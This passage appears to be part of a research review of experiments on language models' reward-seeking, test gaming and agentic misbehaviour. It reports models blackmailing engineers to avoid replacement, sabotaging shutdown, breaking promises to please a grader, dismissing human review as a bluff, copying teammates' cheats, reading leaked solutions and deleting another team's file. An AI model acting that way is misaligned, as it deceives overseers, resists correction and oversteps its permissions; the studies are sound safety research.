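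The effect is hard to explain if training reinforces only actions, since the action and the reward are the same with and without the permission. It makes sense if training also strengthens whatever led to the action. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly argues that exploration determines which motivations the reward function evaluates, where a motivation is a high-level internal feature that shapes behaviour, not a felt desire. On this view, rewarding a model that cheats because it has permission strengthens a different motivation from rewarding one that cheats in spite of its instructions. Inoculation also has a risk. Dubiński and colleagues reported in 2026 that common interventions of this sort can hide misalignment, which then reappears only when certain contexts trigger it.

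### Measuring reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. By this definition, a model that always skips difficult tests out of habit hacks its reward but is not reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model can behave perfectly and pass its tests honestly if the grader rewards good behaviour.

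Reward-seeking is a proxy goal, like "go right" in CoinRun, and is harder to detect. Researchers could expose the CoinRun proxy by moving the coin, but a reward-seeker that correctly predicts its grader gets full reward on every training task, including any its designers add. To distinguish it from a model that does what its developers intend, researchers have to change what the model believes about the grader.

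Models' written reasoning sometimes shows that they are taking the grader into account. In one hand-picked example, a copy of OpenAI's o3 saved late in training was asked for an odd number while a block of metadata showed a grader that rewarded even ones, and it decided to satisfy the grader. But written reasoning is an incomplete record. Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in the internal activations of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes where the model never mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, probes showed distinct internal representations of more and less hackable environments, and the distinction grew over training. When researchers steered the model against its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is better evidence than a probe alone that the model was using the representation.

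Putting the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well either, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues show GPT-5.5 treating a contrast between grader and user as a sign of an evaluation, and siding with the user for that reason. They therefore instil the beliefs by fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that all describe a world in which the belief is true, and the researchers train the model being studied on them. The documents describe what is rewarded but never show an AI acting on it, because a model trained on such examples could simply imitate them.

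The first version of the experiment instilled one preference at a time and failed. A model organism trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, over explicit loops. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law and started writing them. Similarly, a model that adopts the grader's preference might only be inferring that users share it.

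The final version sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers some feature of the code and that another authority, such as users, prefers the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. If the feature appears in a share $r_1$ of the first copy's solutions and a share $r_2$ of the second copy's, the measure is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{r_1}{1-r_1} - \ln\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}$$

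A positive value means the model agrees with the grader. The measure uses the logarithm of the odds because a rate already near 0 or 1 has little room to move closer to that limit. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent multiplies the odds by 1.5, while a rise from 89 to 99 per cent multiplies them by about 12.

The features were deliberately trivial: whether code used comprehensions or loops, whether it used single or double quotation marks, and whether it handled errors gracefully or stopped at once. Højmark and colleagues used about 4,600 documents to teach each belief, and trained each copy on two opposing sets. To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and found that it could tell them apart on short Python tasks. When the grader-pleasing version learned that the grader wanted comprehensions and users wanted loops, it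 wrote comprehensions 81 percentage points more often than under the reverse beliefs. The results for the user-pleasing version were less clear, and it leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the unmodified model already favoured the grader.

### Promises at two stages of training

They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run of o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader over each rival authority rose from early to late checkpoints. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the simplest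 alternative explanation, that later checkpoints just absorb documents better, because then all the gaps should have grown. The rise was steep on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

The choice of quotation marks is harmless, so a further experiment tested honesty. In one condition, the documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task by any means and a leadership that demanded honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it could complete its task only with that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise, from about 300 runs per condition, and the odds ratio between the conditions.

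| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint sometimes wrote out the choice in its reasoning. In one run, it wrote that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, that an honest failure would not pass the grader's tests, and that it would therefore make the promise and break it.

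Before any of this fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at a rate close to 87 per cent, so the belief that the grader rewards completion changed little. The belief that the grader rewards honesty lowered the rate to 9 per cent, even though the leadership in that condition wanted the task completed. In both conditions, the model's behaviour matched what it believed the grader rewarded. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below where it had started, perhaps because reading so much about promises made honesty more salient, regardless of who favoured it. The absolute figures are therefore less reliable than the difference between the conditions, since both copies read about promises.

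A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, also found a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint. Tests in the prompt showed hardly any change between the two checkpoints. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, both reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and acted to please them in 39 to 42 per cent. Either the change seen in the other tests was specific to beliefs instilled by training, or the prompted tests were too obvious to detect it.

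Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the test files. The shift towards the grader's preference between comprehensions and loops, averaged over the three rival authorities, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so these models had learned something more general than that behaviour. Because the researchers compared each model before and after the same kind of training, this is fairly direct evidence that a loophole in the environment increases reward-seeking.

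The evidence from o3 is less direct. It comes from one training run, and there was no comparison run with the loopholes closed or with less varied tasks, so we can't tell which feature of the environments mattered. The tasks were also short and simple compared with the long projects that agents now take on.

### A null result on Olmo 3

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment during a training course, using Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The effect did not replicate. The author released the code, the documents and every output, which makes the null result easier to examine than the original, since outsiders can't obtain the o3 checkpoints.

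The two results could both be right. The o3 comparison follows one model from early to late in a production run, whereas Olmo's developers may have used too little reinforcement learning, or graders with too few loopholes, to make the model attend to the grader. If honest work earns as much reward as thinking about the grader, training gives the model no incentive to do the latter. Olmo may also have had different tendencies before reinforcement learning. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies how these tendencies shape what the training amplifies, and describes a rich-get-richer effect. EleutherAI's comparison of GPT-OSS and Qwen provides a practical example, as the two models responded very differently to similar training.

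It is also possible that the method missed reward-seeking in Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and the fine-tuning many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model might only reflect a poor set-up. Even after these adjustments, models often failed to recall the instilled beliefs mid-task. After training that demonstrably taught it to edit test files, Kimi K2.5 favored the grader over the user by only 7 percentage points. A much milder tendency in Olmo could easily have been too small to distinguish from noise.

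It would help a great deal to train Olmo 3 to edit its test files and then apply the same method. If the method detected a large shift towards the grader, the null result on the ordinary checkpoint would become convincing. If it still detected nothing, the null result would be very weak evidence about Olmo, because the method could be unable to detect such a shift.

### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

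In mazes, more varied training levels removed proxies such as "go to the corner", but variety may strengthen reward-seeking. The argument starts from Mallen and Shlegeris's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, in which training strengthens patterns of thought that lead to reward, and patterns that were more likely before training have an advantage. Varied tasks could therefore favour the habit of asking what the grader will reward, because every task can reinforce it, while only spreadsheet tasks reinforce a trick for one kind of spreadsheet.

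*Physics of RL*, a forum post from March 2026, presents a toy model of this. Each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about the grader or doesn't, and each approach has its own skill level, which improves with practice and can eventually become perfect. Practice in one environment also improves skill in similar ones.

A simplified calculation shows how variety enters. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that include reasoning about the grader, starting at a small value $p_0$, and let $G$ be the amount by which such attempts are likelier to succeed than ordinary ones. If training follows the gradient of the average reward and the log-odds of $p$ are what it adjusts, then while $p$ is small,

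$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx G\,p^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{1}{p(t)} \approx \frac{1}{p_0} - \int_0^t G\,ds$$

The growth rate has one factor of $p$ because reward can reinforce the habit only when it occurs, and another because a given change in log-odds barely changes the probability of a rare habit. Doubling $p$ therefore makes the habit grow four times as fast.

In a single environment, ordinary skill improves too, and $G$ shrinks to zero. Call the total advantage accumulated by then $A$. If $A$ is less than $1/p_0$, the habit never takes off. Now suppose $N$ environments train in parallel, each with its own ordinary skill to learn, and the habit carries over fully between them. The habit accumulates $NA$, and it takes off when

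$$N \gtrsim \frac{1}{p_0 A}$$

With $A = 10$, that takes about 100 environments for a habit that initially appears in one attempt in a thousand, and about 1,000 for one that appears in one attempt in ten thousand. This boundary is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and *Physics of RL* reports a roughly straight boundary from its simulations, including some where environments differ in similarity and difficulty. A low starting probability therefore gives limited protection, because enough variety in the environments can make up for it.

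The result depends on conditions that nobody has yet measured in a large training run. Reasoning about the grader must give an advantage on average, and it must carry over between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. The model also assumes that ordinary improvement at the task doesn't help attempts that include reasoning about the grader. This assumption is probably unrealistic, according to the post, and an agent that reasons about the grader does still need the skill to write the code. The post adds that dropping the assumption in the natural way would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

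Commenters raised two good objections. First, if reward-seeking only works when combined with ordinary skill, the extra reasoning it requires may not be worthwhile, and the toy model doesn't account for this. Second, training on a variety of environments doesn't favour reward-seeking alone, since arithmetic and most of the reasoning skills that developers hope to produce also help in many environments. The toy model predicts that variety favours whatever is useful everywhere. Whether that is an interest in graders or general competence depends on the graders, and a loophole that recurs across many environments would favour an interest in graders.

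*Physics of RL* proposes testing such models on small systems in which researchers can set the advantages themselves. Van der Weij and colleagues have since made some progress towards this in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their *Trait Selection Decomposition* is a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it against several reinforcement-learning pipelines. Arguments about which traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and the framework is meant to quantify them so that researchers can compare and test them.

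The basic quantity in any such account is the covariance between having a trait and earning reward. If a share $p$ of attempts have the trait, and it raises the average reward by $G$, the covariance is $p(1-p)G$. Suppose 10 per cent of attempts mention the grader, and they succeed 60 per cent of the time against 50 per cent for the rest. The covariance is then $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.009$. Researchers can calculate this for each environment from training logs and find, before the trait is common, which environments make it more common. They could then repair or remove those environments. The covariance within one environment is only part of the explanation, because a trait can also spread without any advantage of its own, by carrying over from other traits or environments.

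### Training on good behaviour

Rewarding a language model for honesty might also improve its behavior in other situations, just as the effects of rewarding cheating can spread. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. A language model generated a realistic conversation for each combination, along with criteria for a good response. In one conversation, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots 50 minutes before an important visit, while most of the robots are in the middle of a job. A good response avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic gain and includes a plan for undoing the change.

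One model was trained on the usual mixture of tasks, and a second on the same mixture with 5 per cent replaced by these conversations, using the same total computation. The second model did better on 44 of 53 alignment evaluations built by other people, and scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 deteriorations were statistically significant. The second model improved on tests of reward hacking and of deception while using tools, although none of the added conversations trained good behaviour in tool use.

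The control experiments are the strongest part of the study. When the added 5 per cent covered only health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including reward hacking in code. When the added data excluded health and science, the model improved on health and mental-health evaluations. Overlap between the training topics and the tests therefore can't account for the gains. The researchers suspect that training strengthens broad tendencies shared across situations. Their data modestly support this. Across a range of OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment evaluations have an average correlation of 0.107, which is more than chance would produce but far less than a single underlying trait would produce.

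Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the main part of this work with open models and data. On GPT-OSS-20B they found the same pattern, with gains in domains left out of training and on separate alignment benchmarks. The effects were much weaker on other models, which they attributed to the quality of their synthetic data and to newer models having less room to improve. Hacking also generalised readily in GPT-OSS models in EleutherAI's experiment. Training on a narrow behaviour may simply spread widely in this family, in which case results from it alone would exaggerate both the danger of training that rewards hacking and the benefit of training on good traits.

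These findings count against the view that more reinforcement learning inevitably makes models worse. The content of even a small part of the training environments can matter a good deal. But the findings don't show that the improved model has stopped trying to satisfy graders. A reward-seeking model would also become more honest if many of its graders rewarded honesty, particularly in situations that resembled an evaluation. Jagadeesh and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. Their model resisted harmful prompts and later harmful fine-tuning better than the baseline, though they say that further work must isolate the causes. Giving both models opposite beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, would directly test whether the improved model still tries to satisfy graders.

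### Behaviour copied from a teacher

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2026 that supervised fine-tuning causes many of the safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models. In this stage, which usually comes before reinforcement learning, a model learns to reproduce example responses, often written by another model, its teacher. The discussion so far has assumed that the behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, but a researcher who studied only the reinforcement-learning environments would miss the origin of those properties.

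Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, asked why removing bad examples from fine-tuning data has so little effect. They studied three traits of a Gemini model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning: expressing negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. They compared Gemini's training with Olmo's and traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher model. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's responses with another model's removed both traits, whereas deleting the prompts did not.

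Oddly, deleting responses had less effect than replacing them with a different teacher's. This may be because the original teacher's other responses still carry traces of the trait too faint for a filter to catch, while a different teacher's responses demonstrate an alternative. Engels and Nanda don't know which features of the data are responsible. The choice of teacher affected negative emotion less, perhaps because their prompts left that behaviour largely unspecified.

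The two stages can be linked, because a teacher may have learned its behaviour through reinforcement learning. Engels and Nanda point out that this is useful: once developers have trained a teacher to behave well, passing the behaviour on is easier. A habit learned from a faulty grader could be passed on in the same way, to a model that never trained in the faulty environment.

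## Tests that change the situation a language-model agent is in

A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so researchers can put the same model in different situations and attribute differences in its behaviour to the situation. They usually compare two scenarios that differ in one feature, such as whether the model reads in an email that the company plans to replace it. A model's output is partly random and may differ even on identical input, so researchers run each scenario many times and compare the share of runs in which a given behaviour occurs.

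The number of runs limits what such a comparison can detect. With 84 runs per scenario, a measured rate of 50 per cent could easily be off by 11 percentage points. A behaviour that never appears in 1,000 runs could still have a true rate of 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a model that performs a million tasks a day would show the behaviour 3,000 times.

### Threats and conflicting goals

The best-known tests of this kind are in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes them as stress tests in simulated companies. Willison's blog post *Agentic Misalignment* traces the study's blackmail scenario to an earlier test of Claude Opus 4. In that test, the model had access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair.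 The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

Anthropic then tested 16 models from several companies, separately varying whether the model was threatened with replacement and whether the goal in its instructions, such as serving American interests, conflicted with the company's new direction. With both pressures present, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. Either pressure alone was enough to produce harmful behaviour in some models, and such behaviour almost disappeared when both were removed. Since the rest of the scenario stayed the same, the pressures caused the difference. But the researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to protect its goal, so the rates don't estimate how often blackmail would occur in ordinary use.

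A model that rarely blackmails anyone may be refusing, or it may never get as far as the choice. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, separate these explanations by splitting the rate of harmful action into two factors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{decision}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{decision})$$

If 20 of 100 runs reach a decision and the model chooses the harmful action in 15 of those 20, the rate of harmful choices across all runs is 15 per cent. The rate would be the same if all 100 runs reached a decision and the model chose the harmful action in 15. But in the first case, the model chooses the harmful action in three quarters of the runs that reach a decision.

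Jaipersaud and Creager tested one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on conflicts in which it could keep an assigned goal only by doing harm. They presented the same conflicts in eight ways, ranging from a few lines of text with a one-token answer to a simulated mailbox that the model had to explore with tools. Adding a fictional story made the model more likely to refuse, although the conflicts' ranking by risk stayed roughly the same. The rate of harmful action rose when the model had to respond with a tool call instead of free text, and fell the more it had to discover the facts for itself.

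In the simulated environments, the low rates of harm came mostly from runs in which the agent never reached a decision, so they are weak evidence that the model would decide against doing harm. A more capable agent that explored the mailbox thoroughly might do harm more often.

The stakes also affected the model's behaviour. Jaipersaud and Creager repeatedly asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe, and used the answers to place the goals on a scale of importance and the harms on a scale of severity. When the model gave one-token answers, the sum of the two effects accounted for over half of the variation across conflicts left out of the fitting. A more important goal raised the log-odds of harm by about the same amount whatever the harm was. The goals from well-known published tests fell near the middle of the importance scale, so a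 test with a more important goal should produce more harm, at least for this model.

### When an ambiguous task looks like self-preservation

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged their own shutdown. The models were working through a series of maths problems when they received a message saying that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when instructed to allow a shutdown. This looked like the behaviour that the theorems on power-seeking predict for most goals.

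In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the shutdown scenario and ran several versions of it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times each. In the original version, the model had to submit all its answers at the end to complete its task, so a shutdown partway through meant losing the work.

| Version | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| Shutdown message partway through the task | 7% |
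| Same, with advance notice that the model must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Same, with a statement that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| Same, and the model learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No statement of precedence, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

In the versions with a shutdown partway through, any action other than immediately asking for the next problem counted as a failure to comply. This included submitting answers early or saving results, which a conscientious employee might also do. The 93 per cent failure rate in the first version is therefore not a rate of sabotage. Palisade counted only successful sabotage and would have reported a lower figure.

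When the model had advance notice and still failed to comply, its written reasoning always mentioned the need to finish the task or save its progress. It had two instructions that it could not both follow, and nobody had told it which mattered more. The team's clearer instructions settled this and corrected a smaller misunderstanding, in which the model sometimes did nothing because it believed this was how to accept a shutdown. The rise from 84 to 100 per cent therefore comes from two changes to the wording.

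The version in which the shutdown comes after the task is the best test of a survival motive. A model that only wanted to finish the maths would no longer have a reason to resist, while one that wanted to stay in operation would have as much reason as before. Gemini complied every time, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs.

The threat to wipe and replace the model is less informative because it appeared only alongside the statement that shutdown took precedence, and such an explicit instruction could outweigh a moderate wish to survive. Adding the threat to the ambiguous version would have shown more. The model may also not have believed the threat. In the first version, Gemini wondered in 33 per cent of its failures whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. When it had been told in advance to allow a shutdown, that share rose to 89 per cent, and failures without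 any such suspicion fell from about 620 to about 18 per 1,000 runs.

Palisade's follow-up found that clearer wording reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Palisade's wording also worked less well than the DeepMind team's when the team tried it in its version of the scenario. The team concluded that behaviour in this scenario depends too much on wording for the scenario to measure a mild preference for survival, and said that its results don't rule one out.

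A commenter on the post objected that instrumental convergence predicts that models will prevent a shutdown to finish a task. The commenter held that the models do follow this reasoning but, for now, give explicit instructions more weight. One author replied that a model can reason that a shutdown would interfere with its current task without having a general tendency to preserve itself, and that the results are no evidence of such a tendency. The two agree about most of the behaviour but disagree about how far it would extend. Ranking the instructions removed the problem here, but users rarely rank their instructions, and an agent on a long project almost always has an unfinished task.

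### What models infer about tests and graders

A test shows how a model behaves in the situation it thinks it is in, which may not be the one the researchers meant to create, as when Gemini suspected that the shutdown was a puzzle. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can recognise tests. The researchers asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript is rated more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

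A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about the possibility unprompted, and doing either does not show that it behaves differently as a result. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic looked for a difference in behaviour by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether its situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was a test.

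This comparison is correlational, unlike the comparisons between versions of the scenario. The researchers chose which runs contained a threat of replacement, but they did not choose the runs in which the model stated "this is real" in its reasoning, so the two groups of runs may differ in other ways. For example, reading the emails closely might make the model more likely both to notice that the story is contrived and to think of a harmless alternative. The runs in which it calls the situation a test would then contain less blackmail even if that belief had no effect. Causation could also run in the opposite direction, if a model already inclined towards blackmail tends to describe the situation as real and urgent.

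To establish the effect of the belief, researchers would have to change only that belief. Writing "this is real" in the prompt might make the model more suspicious. Training two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about graders, is more promising but harder.

Recognising a test doesn't reliably make a model behave well. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a forum post from 2026, reports that versions of o3 saved during its reinforcement learning often identified alignment tests correctly, reasoned about them at length and then chose the misaligned action. In almost every environment, the model seemed to be working out what the grader would reward rather than whether the scenario was real.

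The post's toy environment isolates this tendency by leaving out the story. As in the earlier example of o3 and the odd number, a hint about reward contradicts the instructions. Nothing in the task pretends to be a real situation, so the model has no deception to see through. The researchers could then vary one detail at a time and record how often the model followed the hint:

- The label on the hint had a large effect. Late in training, the model followed hints labelled "reward", "score" or "grade", but not hints labelled "cost" or "loss", which would be bad to increase.
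- Disguising the hint didn't protect against it. The model decoded a version written in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable, and then followed it.
- Telling the model that following the hint would be misaligned, and that nobody wanted it to, reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it late in training.
- Saying that a human would review any response that broke the instructions did not eliminate it either. In some runs, the model reasoned that the threat of review was probably a bluff.

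The late version followed the hint more often than both the early version and the o3 that OpenAI released, which had also received safety training. One of the researchers thinks the safety training partly removed the tendency and partly taught the model to recognise alignment tests, but says nobody can yet tell how much it did of each. These results are most useful for showing which cues the model responds to. Because printing the wrong kind of number harms nobody, they don't show how far the model would go for a reward when more was at stake.

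### Copying a teammate's accepted cheat

Agents increasingly work in teams, where each agent's situation includes what the others have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments at Harvard Business School on how this affects cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade the ways of passing that test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. When agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent broke the rule.

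Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code, labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent when it contained only honest work.

Those two figures exaggerate the record's effect. Agents saw a cheat if a teammate had happened to cheat earlier, not because Vaid had chosen them to see one. Some problems probably tempt agents more than others, and teams working on those would have more cheats in the record and more cheating later, even without any copying. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of agents cheated, so the teams with only honest work in the record probably faced less temptation to begin with.

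Later experiments fixed this by planting the record. Vaid showed agents the code of a real cheater from the earlier teams and changed one feature at a time, with 78 agents for each number of accepted cheats:

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The effect of one accepted cheat is still very large, at 41 to 77 percentage points. Luna cheated 44 per cent of the time with no cheat in view, probably because one sentence in the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that sentence. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and instructions without that sentence.

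Agents might copy an accepted cheat because its acceptance suggests that cheating is allowed, or because it shows them how to cheat. The experiments support both explanations. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered Luna's cheating rate from 96 to 68 per cent, although the code shown was identical, so approval matters. But the lower rate was still far above that of lone agents. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Catching a cheat therefore gives limited protection if other agents can still read the code.

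Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat than afterwards. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat in the record was unlabelled and 82 per cent if it was labelled "accepted". The same kind of warning helped in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled code and Vaid had planted one persistent cheater. After three further rounds, 30 per cent of agents were cheating if the honest agents stayed silent and 12 per cent if they posted warnings.

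The models' parameters never changed in these experiments, so any lasting effect had to come from the text the agent could read. When agents started a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70 per cent among those that had earlier seen a cheat accepted and 32 per cent among those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared, with rates of 39 and 32 per cent.

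*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), a randomised experiment with several companies' models, found a weaker effect. In 60 teams that mixed different models, 60.0 per cent of agents cheated when a planted teammate stayed silent, 65.0 per cent when it was honest and 71.7 per cent when it cheated. The teammate had no influence on the three models that cheated most. The teammate posted its message only after every agent had run the tests once. By then many agents had already chosen an approach, and the GPT agents submitted their work without reading the message. In Vaid's experiments, the record was available from the start, so the influence of other agents may depend on whether their work arrives before an agent has chosen its approach.

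Models also differed in Vaid's experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test in all of them. It probably could have cheated, since it had evidently found the fault. However, Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found the opposite ranking of companies, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5.

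### The same scenarios with different models

Researchers can instead keep the scenarios fixed and change the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated in the same 25 scenarios. The tasks are ordinary, and cheating includes crossing a boundary as well as fooling a scorer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a file that another team was still using.

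OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 per cent. Because the scenarios were identical, a spread this wide must come from the models and the way their developers trained them, although situations also strongly affect behaviour. Models from one company can also differ a great deal, as Google's newer Gemini 4 models cheated in between 8.0 and 19.5 per cent of runs.

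Small differences in these scores mean little. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1 per cent has a 95 per cent interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. An average over scenarios also doesn't show whether a model cheats often in a few scenarios or occasionally in all of them. A model scores 4 per cent if it always cheats in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others, or if it cheats in 4 per cent of the runs of every scenario. In the first case, developers could look for a specific weakness, whereas in the second the model could cheat at any task.

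A company's models may get low scores on one set of scenarios and still cheat elsewhere. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations and warns that a model may appear to have a skill when it has only exploited the test. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1 per cent.

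In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) took 89 realistic programming tasks and left a folder containing the reference solution and the tests in each agent's workspace, as if by accident. Software recorded every time an agent opened those files, so no person or model had to judge whether it had cheated. Five models attempted each task once under each of five sets of instructions, which ranged from no warning to a rule that named the folder and banned reading it.

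| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | "There may be a leak" | "Don't open solutions or tests" | Folder named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

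(The column headings paraphrase the instructions.) The vague warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Roth and colleagues consider this the most realistic condition, because designers can ask an agent not to cheat but can't name a weakness they don't know about. Gemini's rate rose with the vague warning, from 41 of 86 runs to 52 of 87, an increase small enough to be chance. In one of these runs, Gemini's reasoning addressed whether using the reference solution would be an unintended exploit and concluded that it was legitimate problem-solving.

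As in the shutdown scenario, ambiguity may explain part of the behaviour in runs without a warning. The folder contained a note saying what the files were for, but the note, as Roth and colleagues reproduce it, didn't forbid opening them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user that it had done so and offered to redo the task without them. The software counted this as a hack, as it did runs in which an agent copied the solution. The figures for runs with an explicit ban are easier to interpret, though some ambiguity remained. In one of these runs, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the ban covered reading the files but not other uses of them.

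Agents cheated more on harder tasks. This fits the point about training that loopholes are most useful where honest work fails, but harder tasks also take longer, which gives an agent more time to come across the folder. Under the vague warning, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of a run, so many agents opened the files before spending long on an honest attempt.

Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on two other tests of cheating. On ImpossibleBench, the source of Vaid's faulty tests, all four cheated on 78 to 100 per cent of the tasks that couldn't be completed honestly. On EvilGenie, another set of programming tasks, none cheated more than 2 per cent of the time. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often when the temptation was a folder of solutions and least often when it was a faulty test, so a ranking of models from one kind of temptation may not hold for another.

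## Incidents and observations outside the laboratory

In laboratory experiments, researchers deliberately give models opportunities to misbehave, such as a planted folder or a faulty test, and nobody outside the experiment is harmed if a model takes one. In 2026, however, several companies found that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag, from a fictional company's computer. Because breaking in is the assigned task, the models ran without some of the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computers.

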